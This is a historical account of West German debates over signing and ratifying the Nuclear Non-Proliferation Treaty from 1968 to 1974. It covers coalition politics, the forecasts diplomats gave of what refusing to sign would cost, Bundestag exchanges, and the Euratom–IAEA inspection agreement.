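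It is harder to tell where the defence minister, Gerhard Schröder (CDU, no relation to the later SPD chancellor), stood on the treaty. As foreign minister in 1965 he had said publicly that Bonn could renounce acquiring nuclear weapons once NATO had a shared force, but Washington had since dropped the plan for that force. In February 1969 he told the new American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that there was "no issue whatsoever" of national German authority over nuclear weapons or of national production. This rebuts the suspicion that he wanted a German bomb, but it does not show that he wanted to sign, since he could have held this view and still thought the treaty superfluous.

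Helmut Schmidt, the SPD's parliamentary leader, had doubts about the treaty but expected the coalition to sign it. He had no patience with officials who worked against Foreign Minister Brandt, and in February 1967 he indicated publicly that in Brandt's place he would have dismissed Wilhelm Grewe, the West German ambassador to NATO.

### Two ways of opposing the treaty

Grewe's offence was to criticise the treaty in public. He belonged to a group of diplomats who wanted to keep West Germany out of the treaty as much as Strauss did but went about it differently. The group also included Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's commissioner for disarmament, and Alois Mertes, who worked in his part of the Foreign Office. Their critics there called them "fundamentalists" and described themselves as pragmatists and realists.

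Strauss treated the treaty as a yes-or-no question. The diplomats preferred to ask what a "good" treaty would look like, one that West Germany might eventually be able to join. This let them propose improvements, such as a shorter duration, a narrow definition of control, lighter inspections and better protection against Soviet threats. Each was reasonable on its own, and other countries without nuclear weapons wanted several of them too. As long as one request remained open, Bonn could answer "not yet" instead of no, and if the treaty meanwhile failed for other reasons, West Germany would escape the blame.

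In the Wilson Center's reading, the hidden premise was that nobody could get a good treaty. That is plausible but hard to prove of any one person. Schnippenkötter (1968), in *Report No. 597 from Swidbert Schnippenkötter, Geneva*, wrote that Bonn could settle the outstanding issues and should then decide. He may have meant it, but in the same telex he advised the government never to name a date for its decision. Without a deadline, Bonn's conditions would come very close to a refusal if the officials handling them were in no hurry to settle them.

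In September 1968 Strauss told CSU colleagues that it had been a "big mistake" to "allow" Brandt and the Foreign Office to enter into "detailed negotiations", which he thought obscured what was fundamentally wrong with the treaty. He had a point, because every improvement Bonn obtained also removed a reason for staying out of the treaty.

The ambassadors' public statements made Brandt look unable to run his own ministry. In February 1969 their remarks at a defence conference in Munich caused another row. Parliament held a special debate about it, and the Bundestag record lists Kiesinger, Rainer Barzel, who led the Union's deputies, and Hans-Dietrich Genscher of the FDP among the speakers. Brandt never took Schmidt's advice about Grewe, who stayed at NATO until 1971.

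### The letters of July 1968

Strauss wrote to Brandt on 2 July 1968, the day after the treaty opened for signature. He enclosed a note that he said came from "French friends" and asked for Brandt's comments (*Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Federal Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 1968).

An unnamed writer claimed in the note that Washington and Moscow had misunderstood each other over the words "indirect control". The Americans read them narrowly, while the Soviets supposedly took them to cover anything that might lead indirectly to the possession of nuclear weapons, including an alliance with a nuclear power and much civilian research. Moscow could use that reading to push West Germany towards neutrality. The writer advised governments to demand a written Soviet definition before they signed. For once Strauss was passing on the kind of condition the diplomats favoured, one that seemed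 sensible but that Moscow was very unlikely to meet.

Brandt took three weeks to reply. In the meantime, he urged Kiesinger to have the treaty signed in Washington, London and Moscow in early autumn (Brandt, *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, 15 July 1968). Duckwitz had made a similar argument in a memorandum nine days earlier.

Brandt mainly argued that West Germany could not risk behaving like other threshold states. People would regret hesitation by Brazil, India, Japan or Sweden but think no worse of them, whereas West German hesitation would revive a latent mistrust among the country's eastern neighbours and in some influential Western circles. He granted that the signature itself might not count for much, but argued that every week of "unforced hesitation" did harm that even a later signature would not repair. He blamed part of the damage on contradictory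 statements by coalition politicians, including members of the government.

Not everyone in his ministry saw the country's reputation this way. Sigismund von Braun, West Germany's observer at the United Nations, had reported from New York in April that Bonn's attitude to the treaty had earned it some respect. He advised Bonn not to sign until it had settled the American interpretations and guarantees with whoever won the presidential election in November, and to make the treaty part of a wider security arrangement for Europe. He suspected that Moscow wanted the German signature early so that it would owe nothing in return.

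The treaty's prospects were also uncertain that spring. In *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Ruete* (1968), Hans Ruete, a department head in the Foreign Office, reported on a survey of governments without nuclear weapons outside both alliances. He expected 36 of them to vote for the treaty at the United Nations, while 34 would not commit themselves and about as many had yet to answer. Only Gabon and Guinea were opposed. Ruete nevertheless agreed with Braun that Brandt should stay away from the debate, because the communist states would probably present his visit as a German attempt to defeat the treaty. Brandt, who favoured signing, did not attend. Ruete's advice suggests that Brandt's worry about mistrust had some basis.

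By July the General Assembly had endorsed the treaty, and Brandt went through the remaining reasons for delay one at a time:

- The American interpretations were now public. Bonn could quickly clear up anything it still needed for the signature and leave the rest to the ratification debate.
- A conference of countries without nuclear weapons was due to open in Geneva in late August. Most of those attending would already have signed, and Bonn would have an easier time there if it had done the same.
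- Other threshold states had worries like Germany's, but none of them would declare solidarity with Bonn or defend it. "We are remaining alone", he wrote.
- The European Commission saw no conflict between the treaty and Euratom, provided that member states declared on signing that the inspection article would take effect only after a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA.

Some people wanted to wait for the American election. Brandt thought this amounted to a vote of no confidence in the current administration and the Senate majority, with which Bonn would still have to deal. Others wanted to wait even longer, but that would bring the treaty into West Germany's own election campaign, which "might break up the Grand Coalition". If Bonn then signed under pressure, nationalists would accuse the coalition parties of betraying the country and Moscow would claim a victory. Signing promptly would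 keep the treaty out of the campaign and leave the detailed examination until ratification, after the election.

Brandt (1968) replied to Strauss on 25 July in *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Franz J. Strauß*, forwarding a paper by Schnippenkötter without offering an opinion of his own. According to Schnippenkötter, the superpowers knew they disagreed about "control" and had reached agreement only by leaving the word undefined, and the Americans had told Bonn that ambiguity on this matter was a virtue. He considered the Soviet reading as legally legitimate as the American one. But he rejected the French writer's claim that Moscow objected to every alliance between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state, because Moscow regarded NATO in its present form as compatible with the treaty. He doubted that anyone could get the Soviets to put their reading in writing, and wanted Bonn to protect itself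 by attaching its own interpretations and reservations when it signed.

Brandt had in effect let Schnippenkötter, an opponent of the treaty, answer Strauss, who also opposed it, and the reply gave Strauss a better argument than the one he had sent in. The CSU's *Bayernkurier* printed Schnippenkötter's paper in full in February 1969, and Strauss was still referring to it that November, according to the Wilson Center.

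### What the invasion of Czechoslovakia changed

Brandt's timetable lasted five weeks, until the Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded Czechoslovakia on 21 August 1968 to end the reform movement known as the Prague Spring. Brandt had claimed, among other advantages, that signing would make policy towards the East easier, "especially for the Czechs".

The invasion of Czechoslovakia hurt Brandt's case for signing most on the question of Soviet intervention. In July he had called the UN Charter's enemy-state articles obsolete and warned that treating them as a reason not to sign would give them new importance. After 21 August it was harder to dismiss Moscow's claim that the articles gave it a right to intervene. Schnippenkötter remarked that the issue won Bonn more understanding abroad than the nuclear industry lobby's objections did, and he hinted that those objections might not be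 true.

He also thought the treaty had lost its value as a contribution to détente. Moscow had made clear that it would resist Bonn's eastern policy until West Germany recognised Poland's western border and the East German state. Joining the NPT could not make up for this resistance or even improve the atmosphere.

The mood in Bonn had changed as well. In *Cablegram from Embassy in Bonn to Department of External Affairs* (1968), the Australian embassy reported on 29 August that West Germans, from the chancellor down, feared attack. The Germans still insisted that the treaty must not harm Euratom or peaceful nuclear energy and must allow a united Europe to possess nuclear weapons, but they had less reason to fear isolation. Minutes of the CDU's federal executive from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung record the view, on 2 September, that Moscow had now taken on the risk of moral and political isolation.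 The US Senate postponed its vote on the treaty until 1969, so the Americans were poorly placed to press other countries to move quickly.

Brandt adjusted and did not announce in his *Speech at the Conference of non-nuclear nations in Geneva, 3 September 1968* that West Germany would sign the treaty. He repeated that West Germany would not make or own nuclear weapons and sought no control over those stored on its territory. Schnippenkötter, who was in Geneva, noted with satisfaction that the speech had still been well received.

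### Four forecasts of what refusal would cost

After the invasion Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office what would happen if West Germany did not sign. On 30 August Ruete passed the question on to Grewe in Brussels, Schnippenkötter in Geneva and Helmut Allardt, the ambassador in Moscow. Otto Hauber, a disarmament specialist in the ministry, wrote a fourth assessment after theirs arrived.

Grewe (1968), the ambassador to NATO, answered first, on 5 September, in *Consequences of a potential German non-signing of the NP Treaty*. He considered NATO and the treaty incompatible in the long run, because Washington had negotiated with the alliance's likely enemy an agreement aimed at one of the alliance's own members. If the treaty failed, it would be "a win for the alliance". If it failed because Germany had not signed, Bonn would face a severe test but could survive it by picking a good moment and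 arguing well. He thought the disillusionment after the invasion of Czechoslovakia offered such a moment. Bonn could say that it had renounced producing nuclear weapons in 1954, so its criticism had nothing to do with wanting a bomb. He hoped that Republican senators in Washington would not commit their presidential candidate by ratifying soon, and added that "maybe one can also contribute towards it".

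A day later Schnippenkötter interpreted "non-signing" mainly as Bonn keeping the question open. He thought the disadvantages would then be "objectively small", though more noticeable in the political atmosphere. They would be limited by a credible promise to stay non-nuclear, sympathy abroad for Germany's reasons, and the possibility that the treaty would fail without any German involvement. He listed many ways this might happen, including a Republican victory, delay in the Senate and continued Soviet pressure on Romania.

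In the most inventive answer, dated 7 September, Allardt suggested that Bonn sign in London and Washington, under certain conditions, but withhold its signature in Moscow until the Soviet Union was more accommodating. A state could join without signing in all three capitals. Allardt's plan would have satisfied the Americans and denied Moscow a ceremony, but it would have weakened the gesture towards the East that Brandt had in mind. Hauber noted that the ministry was still examining the idea on 16 September.

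Hauber (1968), in *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor*, disagreed with all three ambassadors and told Ruete that no one could reduce the different positions to a "common denominator". He expected the treaty to enter into force with nearly every NATO country and all the other non-nuclear members of Euratom as parties. If West Germany stayed out, he argued, it would isolate itself within the alliance on which its safety depended and gain no freedom, since its allies would apply the 1954 restrictions all the more strictly. Staying out would not preserve the European option either, because the other countries needed for a united Europe would be bound by the treaty anyway.

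Hauber also used the record of the negotiations in the way Strauss had feared. He wrote that the superpowers had adopted many of the improvements Bonn had proposed and that other countries with similar interests now felt able to join, so hardly anyone would understand a German refusal. A refusal would also come on top of other events hurting the country's reputation, such as the growth of the far-right NPD and the approaching time limit on prosecuting Nazi crimes.

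On the main points, the three fuller assessments compare as follows.

| | Grewe | Schnippenkötter | Hauber |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty's prospects | May fail or enter into force | May well wither by itself | Will probably enter into force |
| Effect on NATO | A severe but bearable test | Irritation, strongest in the Benelux states, Scandinavia and Canada | Isolation, and strain with Washington |
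| Soviet reaction | Much the same propaganda either way | Louder propaganda but no practical harm | Greater pressure and long-term damage to relations |
| Nuclear fuel and technology | Not examined | Uncertain, perhaps manageable | Serious risk unless Bonn joins the verification agreement |
| A Republican president | Might change the situation | Might weaken the treaty | Would keep to the same policy |
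| Waiting | No compelling reason to sign soon | Keep the question open and name no date | Others will soon see it as a pretext |

These forecasts are closer than they look, because they rest on different assumptions about other countries. Schnippenkötter left out the case in which almost everyone joined and West Germany alone did not, because he thought such a policy lay outside "the realm of realistic considerations". Grewe conceded that if the treaty entered into force, the pressure to sign would continue for years, and that Bonn might then find the consequences of resisting too serious and have to reconsider. Hauber thought this the likely outcome. None of the three was confident that West Germany could stay outside a successful treaty for good, but they disagreed about how likely the treaty was to succeed and how long Bonn could safely wait to find out.

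Hauber was right about the treaty's prospects, and the Republican rescue Grewe had hoped for did not come. Richard Nixon, a Republican, won the presidency in November 1968 and asked the Senate for its consent in February 1969. The Senate gave it in March, and the treaty entered into force a year later.

Schnippenkötter's view of waiting held up better than Hauber's. Hauber had expected foreign governments to lose patience once the Czech crisis calmed down and countries such as Italy, Switzerland and Japan had decided to join. Italy signed in January 1969, but Switzerland did not sign until the day before West Germany, and Japan not until February 1970, so other respected countries were delaying alongside Bonn for longer than Hauber had expected. The superpowers' talks on limiting strategic weapons also opened eleven days before West Germany signed, which fits Schnippenkötter's view of Soviet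 priorities, although Brandt's new government had already announced that it would sign. Hauber's gravest warnings were about a permanent refusal, and they went untested because West Germany signed.

The exercise settled nothing for Kiesinger in September 1968. He had asked one ministry a question and got four answers, while the planning staff under Egon Bahr, Brandt's close adviser, was pressing a fifth. Anyone in the cabinet could therefore find an expert who agreed with him.

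### Strauss's threat to split the Union

Hauber's note and a handwritten note by Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg are both dated 16 September 1968. The Wilson Center cites Guttenberg's note as evidence that Strauss was telling his friends in the CSU that he would end the joint parliamentary group with the CDU if the government prepared to sign the treaty. Guttenberg was a CSU politician who worked in Kiesinger's chancellery, so the chancellor could easily have heard of the threat. However, Strauss seems to have made it among friends and not as an ultimatum.

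After such a split, the CDU and SPD would still have had an ample majority without the CSU. But the CDU would have become the smaller partner, and Kiesinger would have depended on an SPD that could instead govern with the FDP by a margin of two seats. The threat was therefore aimed at Kiesinger personally as much as at the treaty.

Strauss's later conduct offers some evidence of whether he would have carried out his threat. In late 1976 he persuaded the CSU's deputies to end the joint parliamentary group with the CDU so that the CSU could campaign nationwide. When the CDU indicated that it could run candidates in Bavaria in return, the CSU backed down within weeks.

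So Strauss was capable of acting on such a threat, and his deputies would follow him, at least for a time. But the CDU could have made its counter-threat in 1968 too, and the CSU had more to lose then. In 1976 the Union was in opposition and the CSU had no ministries to give up, whereas in 1968 Strauss would have lost the finance ministry in a full break with the government, a year before an election. A short rupture in 1968 therefore seems credible, and a lasting one much less so. The threat of a short one was probably enough, since even a few weeks of open conflict inside the Union could have ended Kiesinger's chancellorship.

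The SPD exerted no comparable pressure. Brandt had warned in July that the treaty might break up the coalition if it came up during the campaign, but he wanted the coalition to survive and finish its work, and he did not threaten to leave if Kiesinger refused to sign. Kiesinger chose to disappoint the SPD, which would complain but stay, because the CSU might walk out.

### Why Kiesinger waited for the election

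Bonn kept asking for improvements to the treaty in the winter of 1968–69. In late January Duckwitz instructed the embassy in Washington to explain that Bonn's attitude to the treaty was shaped above all by the Soviet Union's discriminatory treatment of West Germany. This was a real grievance, but Washington could do little about it and Moscow did not want to address it. The arguments in the ministries grew more bitter and largely repeated themselves, although a slowly growing number of sceptics accepted an eventual signature.

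The Wilson Center gives two reasons why the coalition did not break apart over the treaty. Parliament's term was due to end in the autumn of 1969, and Kiesinger was inclined to postpone the basic decision anyway. Neither camp had much to gain from forcing a crisis so close to an election after which each could hope to govern without the other. The Union was probably also worried about the NPD, which was polling at around 5 per cent, the share a party normally needed to enter parliament. Signing the treaty in the middle of the campaign would have given the NPD an issue to run on. The party won 4.3 per cent on 28 September 1969, and it is unclear whether a signature would have lifted it over the threshold.

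The delay did West Germany less harm abroad than Brandt had feared. When the country signed that November, 93 states had done so, by the count in the State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures*, but only 22 had deposited their ratifications and the treaty was not yet in force. Washington had neither cut off nuclear fuel nor withdrawn its protection. The loss of goodwill that Brandt described is harder to measure. An earlier signature might have brought forward the negotiations that led to the 1970 treaty with Moscow. But if Schnippenkötter was right about Soviet demands, it would have achieved little until Bonn was also ready to discuss borders and East Germany.

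In the short run, Kiesinger achieved his main domestic aims, as the Grand Coalition lasted its full term and the Union entered the election as one group. But his delay left the decision on the treaty to the next government. The SPD and FDP formed that government without the Union, and its ministers approved the signature and the conditions attached to it on 28 November.

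## The Union in opposition, 1969–1973

The election of 28 September 1969 left the Union the largest group in the Bundestag, with 242 of the 496 seats with full voting rights, but the SPD and the FDP together had 254. On 21 October they elected Brandt chancellor with only two votes more than he needed. The Union, which had belonged to every federal government since 1949, now had no ministers. Strauss could therefore no longer hold up a cabinet decision, and his threat to split the Union lost most of its force because there was no Union chancellor to bring down. The Union could still fight the treaty in parliament, but the government could sign it without parliament's approval.

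On 2 October Helmut Schmidt had already told the British Labour Party's conference that an SPD–FDP government would soon sign the treaty. The Union responded with the first initiative of the new Bundestag, a *Große Anfrage*, a list of questions that the government answers in writing and the house then debates. The government replied on 7 November, and the debate followed on 12 November.

### The debate of 12 November 1969

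According to the Bundestag's *10. Sitzung* (1969), the verbatim record of that day, Brandt remarked in the afternoon that nobody had yet argued for a German refusal, so the house was discussing when to sign and no longer whether to. Rainer Barzel, who still led the Union's deputies, called out that the house was discussing how to sign, and Werner Marx added that there were conditions too.

Gerhard Stoltenberg (CDU), who had been research minister until a few weeks earlier, had set this tone in the opening speech. He said the Union shared the aim of non-proliferation and did not want a definitive German no. Gerhard Flämig of the SPD replied that this sounded rather different from what one heard around the country. He read out a passage in which a newspaper close to the CSU compared Brandt to Gustav Bauer, the Social Democratic chancellor who had accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. An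 FDP deputy, Wolfgang Rutschke, said that Strauss and the *Bayernkurier* had called the NPT a "kosmisches Versailles". Rutschke's remark is still second-hand evidence for the famous phrase, but it dates from the years of the quarrel.

Strauss was recovering from an illness and did not attend. In the *Bayernkurier* he dismissed the clarifications that the new government had obtained in Washington and Moscow as a fig leaf for a decision already made. The Union's main speakers in the chamber treated such clarifications as useful and asked for more.

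Stoltenberg wanted an exact guarantee that the IAEA would only check Euratom's findings and would not send its own inspectors to the same plants. The Euratom members had so far agreed on little more than general principles. He warned against leaving the matter until after signature, which he thought would weaken Bonn's bargaining position, and argued that a government should sign a treaty only in full knowledge of its consequences.

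The new foreign minister, Walter Scheel (FDP), answered that Euratom could not negotiate with the IAEA before West Germany signed. The European Commission needed a mandate from all five Euratom members without nuclear weapons, and the other four had already signed. Flämig compared the Union's demand to a snake biting its own tail. The government had the stronger argument, because its plan followed the Commission's advice. Scheel also asked why a parliament should care so much about the government's right to sign and so little about its own right to ratify. The obvious reason was that the Union did not have the votes to stop ratification.

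Stoltenberg also asked who would pay for the inspections. Scheel said that the IAEA's general budget would cover them and that Moscow had confirmed this view in a paper of 6 November. Stoltenberg doubted that countries outside the treaty would pay for inspections they rejected. Scheel replied that a majority of the agency's members decided its budget.

Hans Leussink, the new science minister, had met representatives of the nuclear industry the previous Saturday. He reported that none of them considered staying out of the treaty conceivable, and that they worried more about Euratom's survival than about spying by inspectors. He expected the common nuclear market to break up if West Germany stayed out, because Euratom would then contain a nuclear-weapon state, several treaty members and one outsider.

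Leussink also pointed to the supply of fuel. Euratom's agreement with the United States ran until 1995 and covered 215 tonnes of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors burn, but Euratom's members expected to need about 1,000 tonnes by then. He thought the United States would more readily increase the amount and relax its terms once West Germany had signed. Flämig added that the American Congress could at any time pass a law against countries that had not signed, and that each day's delay in fuel deliveries would cost a power company 300,000 marks.

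Kurt Birrenbach, who dealt with security for the Union, objected, like Schnippenkötter before him, that the superpowers had knowingly left their disagreement over the meaning of "control" unresolved. The Americans had published six interpretations of the treaty, but had explained their reading of "control" only to their NATO allies. Birrenbach wanted Bonn to wait until the Soviet Union had ratified, because only then would it be certain that Moscow had not objected to the published interpretations. He admitted that even then, Moscow's silence would not be legally binding.

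Barzel made the same point in legal terms. He said he had spent the previous evening reading a textbook on Roman law, which defined a contract as a declaration of agreement. He argued that a treaty based on agreement about a disagreement risked an *error in substantia*, a mistake about the subject of a contract that can give a party grounds to contest it. He asked what would happen if, in ten or fifteen years, nuclear and non-nuclear states in Europe set up a joint council of ministers without merging into one state, and whether a seat on that council would bring West Germany close to indirect control.

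Scheel answered by reading out the American interpretations. These allowed allies to consult and plan together and the United States to station warheads on allied territory, but barred it from handing weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, including a multilateral body. Barzel's council could therefore discuss nuclear weapons but not possess them. Scheel did not define "indirect", however, and he quoted only one of the two superpowers. He thought the American reading sufficient because West Germany's security rested on NATO, whose members agreed on it, and a Soviet objection would not change its effect by "one iota". His answer dealt well with defence planning, but Barzel was more concerned that Moscow might one day accuse West Germany of breaking a treaty whose meaning nobody had settled.

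The worry that the NPT might outlast NATO came up again, because from 1969 any member could leave the alliance at a year's notice. Scheel pointed out that Article X of the treaty allowed withdrawal. Birrenbach asked where West Germany was supposed to withdraw to. He said that a national bomb was unthinkable and that the only remaining answer was a European one. Scheel replied that the collapse of NATO would be just as dangerous if West Germany had never joined the treaty. This was hard to dispute, but it did not answer Birrenbach's question about what Bonn could do next.

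Birrenbach asked for a formal reservation like Italy's to keep the European option open. He wanted it to cover purely defensive nuclear weapons as well, such as those for shooting down Soviet missiles, and he wanted the United States and the European partners to confirm it. The sixth American interpretation allowed a united Europe to inherit French or British weapons only once it controlled all its own defence and the foreign policy bearing on its external security, a condition Birrenbach considered unrealistic. Brandt and Scheel refused to go further. No other European government had proposed a joint nuclear force, and Scheel feared that loud German demands for one would look like nuclear ambition and obstruct European unity.

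Birrenbach wanted the Soviet Union to accept, before Bonn signed the treaty, that the UN Charter's ban on force governed its whole relationship with West Germany. This would dispose of Moscow's claim that the Charter's enemy-state articles gave it a right to intervene there. He argued that the German signature was what Moscow wanted most from the treaty, so Bonn would never be in a stronger position to ask. Brandt agreed with the aim but wanted to pursue it in separate talks on renouncing force. He noted that even the Western powers had only promised not to invoke those articles, which were still in the Charter.

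Brandt's method fared better. In the Moscow Treaty of August 1970, the Soviet Union and West Germany renounced force against each other and referred to the UN Charter's general ban on force. In return, Bonn had to accept the existing borders in Europe, as Schnippenkötter had predicted in 1968. Moscow probably would not have made the same promise in exchange for a signature on the NPT alone.

Brandt and Scheel called the treaty a practical lever for making the nuclear powers disarm. Georg Kliesing (CDU) replied that Article VI obliged those powers only to negotiate. West Germany's leverage, he argued, lay in not having signed yet, and the government was about to give that up for nothing. Kliesing was right about the text, but he also insisted that the superpowers decided on arms and disarmament purely according to their own interests. If so, they were unlikely to scrap weapons in exchange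 for a German signature.

### Old letters and a vote in New Delhi

Both sides also cited their opponents' earlier statements. Scheel quoted Stoltenberg as saying in Vienna in May that Bonn might sign by the end of the year. Stoltenberg replied that he had been speaking privately to the head of the IAEA and had added that it could take longer. Brandt mentioned a letter of 16 June in which Birrenbach had told Kiesinger that many questions could be settled only after signature. Barzel then fetched a copy from the Union's archive and read out the rest, in which Birrenbach had called Brandt's proposals unacceptable on the whole and insisted on settling certain other points first.

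Brandt also recalled that on 13 August Kiesinger's cabinet had drawn up a list of questions to clear up. By his account, it contained nearly all of Birrenbach's points but not the demand about the enemy-state articles. The Union was therefore asking Brandt to obtain something that a cabinet under its own chancellor had not made a condition. Barzel replied that the Union's deputies had wanted it all along. The new government had taken the August list to Washington and finished the talks in three days, from 29 to 31 October, and Brandt remarked that this might have happened sooner if people had wanted it to.

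An SPD deputy, Joachim Raffert, asked about a meeting of the Inter-Parliamentary Union in New Delhi the previous Friday, where all the CDU deputies present had voted for a resolution urging countries to sign and ratify the treaty. Birrenbach said the vote was not relevant. Barzel said he would have voted the same way, because one could favour non-proliferation in general and still think that Germany's particular conditions had not been met.

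### What Bonn attached to its signature

Sixteen days after the debate, the cabinet decided to sign the treaty. Scheel and Brandt had already told the deputies what Bonn would declare when it signed and what it would leave out. Their announcements met the Union's demands to the following extent.

| The Union's demand | The government's plan |
|---|---|
| An agreement between Euratom and the IAEA before signature | Sign first, but declare that ratification will wait for the agreement |
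| Protection in case NATO ends before the treaty | Declare that accession presupposes NATO or an equivalent security system |
| A new American guarantee | A statement by the American secretary of state when Bonn signs |
| Freedom for civilian research and industry | Include German interpretations in the note, most of them public since 1968 |
| Soviet acceptance that the ban on force covers all relations with Bonn | Declare that the reminder of the ban in the treaty's preamble fully covers West Germany, and leave the rest to separate talks |
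| A wider reservation for European nuclear weapons | Nothing beyond the American interpretation |
| Soviet ratification without objection to the American interpretations | No such condition |
| Firm disarmament commitments by the nuclear powers | A further statement of what Bonn expects |

The government took up the concerns it could meet with its own declaration or its allies' help. It left out nearly everything that required Moscow's written agreement. Apart from the Euratom condition, which held back ratification, the declarations recorded how West Germany interpreted the treaty but could not bind anyone else to that interpretation.

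The Soviet Union went first anyway, as Birrenbach had wanted. Both superpowers ratified the treaty on 24 November, four days before West Germany signed, though they did not deposit their ratification documents until the following March. The Soviet Union had still not objected to the American interpretations.

### Why ratification took four more years

The inspection agreement took much longer than the speakers of 1969 had suggested. The IAEA first had to decide what it would require of any country that joined the treaty, and a committee of its members worked on those rules from June 1970 until March 1971. The Euratom states then needed a common negotiating position that France could accept, even though France was not joining the treaty. Talks between the Commission and the IAEA began in the autumn of 1971 and produced a text in July 1972, which the IAEA's board approved that September. Denmark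 and Ireland joined the European Communities in January 1973, so they too signed the agreement on 5 April.

During those years, Brandt's treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland caused a bigger dispute in the Bundestag than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brandt signed the Moscow Treaty in August 1970 and the treaty with Poland that December, and the Union attacked both for accepting the loss of Germany's former eastern territories. Several deputies left the coalition parties for the Union, partly over this policy, until the government had lost its twelve-seat lead. On 27 April 1972 Barzel tried to replace Brandt as chancellor through a vote of no confidence and fell two votes short. The next day the Bundestag tied 247 to 247 on the chancellor's budget.

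The two Eastern treaties passed on 17 May only because most of the Union abstained. Barzel had leaned towards accepting them after the government agreed to a joint resolution interpreting them, but Strauss and others would not follow him, and abstention was the most the group could agree on. A vote on the NPT in the same month would probably have divided the Union similarly, and the government could not have been sure of winning it.

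Brandt had no NPT bill to present that spring because the inspection agreement did not yet exist. By the time the agreement's text was ready, he was preparing to lose a vote of confidence on purpose so that the president could dissolve parliament. The election of 19 November 1972 gave the SPD and FDP 271 seats and the Union 225, so the government could now pass the treaty without opposition votes.

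These dates suggest that the agreement was the main cause of the delay. The government put the ratification bill before the Bundesrat within three months of the seven states signing the agreement in April 1973. The struggle over the Eastern treaties may have added to the delay, since ministers with fewer worries at home might have pressed their Euratom partners harder. But if the agreement had been ready a year earlier, the government's lack of a majority would have become the obstacle. The condition that Bonn set in 1969 therefore incidentally kept the treaty out of parliament during the months when the Union could most easily have defeated it.

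### The bill and the first reading

The bill, which the Bundestag printed in September 1973, had a brief summary on the front. Its stated aim was to affirm the treaty's principles so that every country would commit itself to them. According to the summary, West Germany had to ratify partly because other states expected it to. Brandt had made the same argument to Kiesinger in 1968. Under "Alternatives" the government wrote "keine" (none).

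Four years after Stoltenberg had raised the question of costs, the government said that it could not yet give figures. It expected to pay only through its contributions to the IAEA and the European Communities, which might rise. The bill also extended the treaty to West Berlin, provided that the city adopted the law and the Allies kept all their rights there, including those concerning demilitarisation. The government made its case at greater length in the attached memorandum, which included the comparison with the 1954 renunciation and an admission that Article VI was weak.

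The Bundestag held the first reading of the bill on 8 November 1973, together with that of a second bill approving the verification agreement. The Bundestag's *64. Sitzung* (1973) lists only four speakers: Scheel for the government, Birrenbach for the Union, Kurt Mattick for the SPD and Martin Bangemann for the FDP. The debate takes up about 17 pages of the record, compared with 54 in 1969, when six Union deputies spoke. A first reading usually attracts less attention than a final vote, so the difference does not prove that the opposition had lost interest. But the treaty was no longer the new parliament's first dispute, and on the same day the Union used a special debate to attack East Germany for doubling the sum that Western visitors had to exchange.

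Birrenbach spoke for longer than the foreign minister. The case he had made in 1969 needed revising because several of its demands had since been met or overtaken:

- Euratom and the IAEA had concluded their agreement, so the Union could now judge its actual terms.
- The Soviet Union had ratified the NPT without contesting the American interpretations.
- Moscow had renounced force in the treaty of 1970, and in September 1973 West Germany had joined the United Nations. The enemy-state articles remained in the Charter, but Moscow could now less easily treat West Germany as a country outside the normal rules.

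The treaty's long duration, the narrow European option and the disagreement about "control" had not changed. Bonn could no longer improve the text or put off signing, so the Union had to decide whether these defects justified rejecting the treaty. In 1969 it had avoided that choice by asking for more time.

The people involved had also changed. Stoltenberg had left Bonn in 1971 to govern Schleswig-Holstein, and Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg, who had also spoken in 1969, had died in 1972. Barzel resigned as leader of the Union's deputies in May 1973, after they rejected, by 101 votes to 93, his advice to support joining the United Nations, another step connected with Brandt's policy towards the East. Karl Carstens, who had run Kiesinger's chancellery, succeeded him.

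Birrenbach was the obvious spokesman for those who might accept the treaty. He had backed its principle in 1969 and had always asked for specific terms that a government could try to obtain. Strauss led those who rejected it, as he had since 1967. Mertes, by now a CDU deputy, gave this wing an expert who knew the negotiations as well as Birrenbach did. On the day of the first reading, Mertes questioned the government about East Germany's new exchange rules but did not speak on the NPT. The bill then went to committee.

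## The arguments for and against ratification in 1974

The Bundestag's Foreign Affairs Committee spent two full days on the bill. It dealt mainly with worries that the treaty might rule out a future European nuclear force and that it might give Moscow a new way to interfere in Western Europe. The committee recommended ratification, but eight of its 15 Union members opposed it.

Four deputies wrote the committee's report to the Bundestag: Birrenbach and Mertes for the Union, Alfons Pawelczyk for the SPD and Martin Bangemann for the FDP. Birrenbach favoured ratification but was ill when the full house took up the bill on 20 February 1974. According to the verbatim record, the Bundestag's *81. Sitzung* (1974), Mertes therefore read out Birrenbach's text and then argued against ratification on behalf of the eight opponents. He asked the house to excuse the length of his speech, since all the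 other speakers would support ratification.

### What both wings of the Union accepted

Neither wing argued for a West German bomb. Birrenbach wrote that all the Union's deputies would solemnly confirm the 1954 renunciation within the alliance, and Mertes said the opponents wanted to keep it out of political good sense. Carstens, who was going to vote for the treaty, reaffirmed the renunciation for the whole group and reminded the SPD that it had voted against the 1954 agreements.

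The coalition wanted to hear the same from the CSU. Alfred Seidl, who led the party in the Bavarian parliament, had written that if no European nuclear force emerged within a reasonable time, every West German government would have to consider nuclear weapons for its own army. Pawelczyk pressed the CSU to disown this statement. Richard Stücklen, the leader of its deputies in Bonn, answered that Strauss had never wanted national control of nuclear weapons and that Seidl had expressed only his own view. At least one prominent CSU politician was still considering a national bomb in 1974, but nobody in the chamber supported the idea.

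The two wings also shared most of their complaints about the treaty. Birrenbach thought they differed less than it seemed, and mainly over how seriously to take the danger that Moscow would misinterpret the treaty.

### The case for waiting

Mertes first objected to the timing. He said other countries had been unable to change the wording of Articles I and II and had accepted it on trust in 1968 because they hoped for disarmament and a real easing of East-West tension. The invasion of Czechoslovakia soon disappointed that hope. Between 1970 and 1973 Bonn and the Western powers concluded further agreements with the East, and by 1973 the two sides were quarrelling over what these meant, especially for Berlin. Mertes concluded that ambiguous agreements with Moscow had created new tensions, and that Bonn should put off ratifying the NPT until the direction of détente, European unity and the alliance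 was clearer.

He denied that the opponents were voting no only because they knew the treaty would pass. If they had been the majority, he said, they would have ratified the verification agreement and postponed the NPT.

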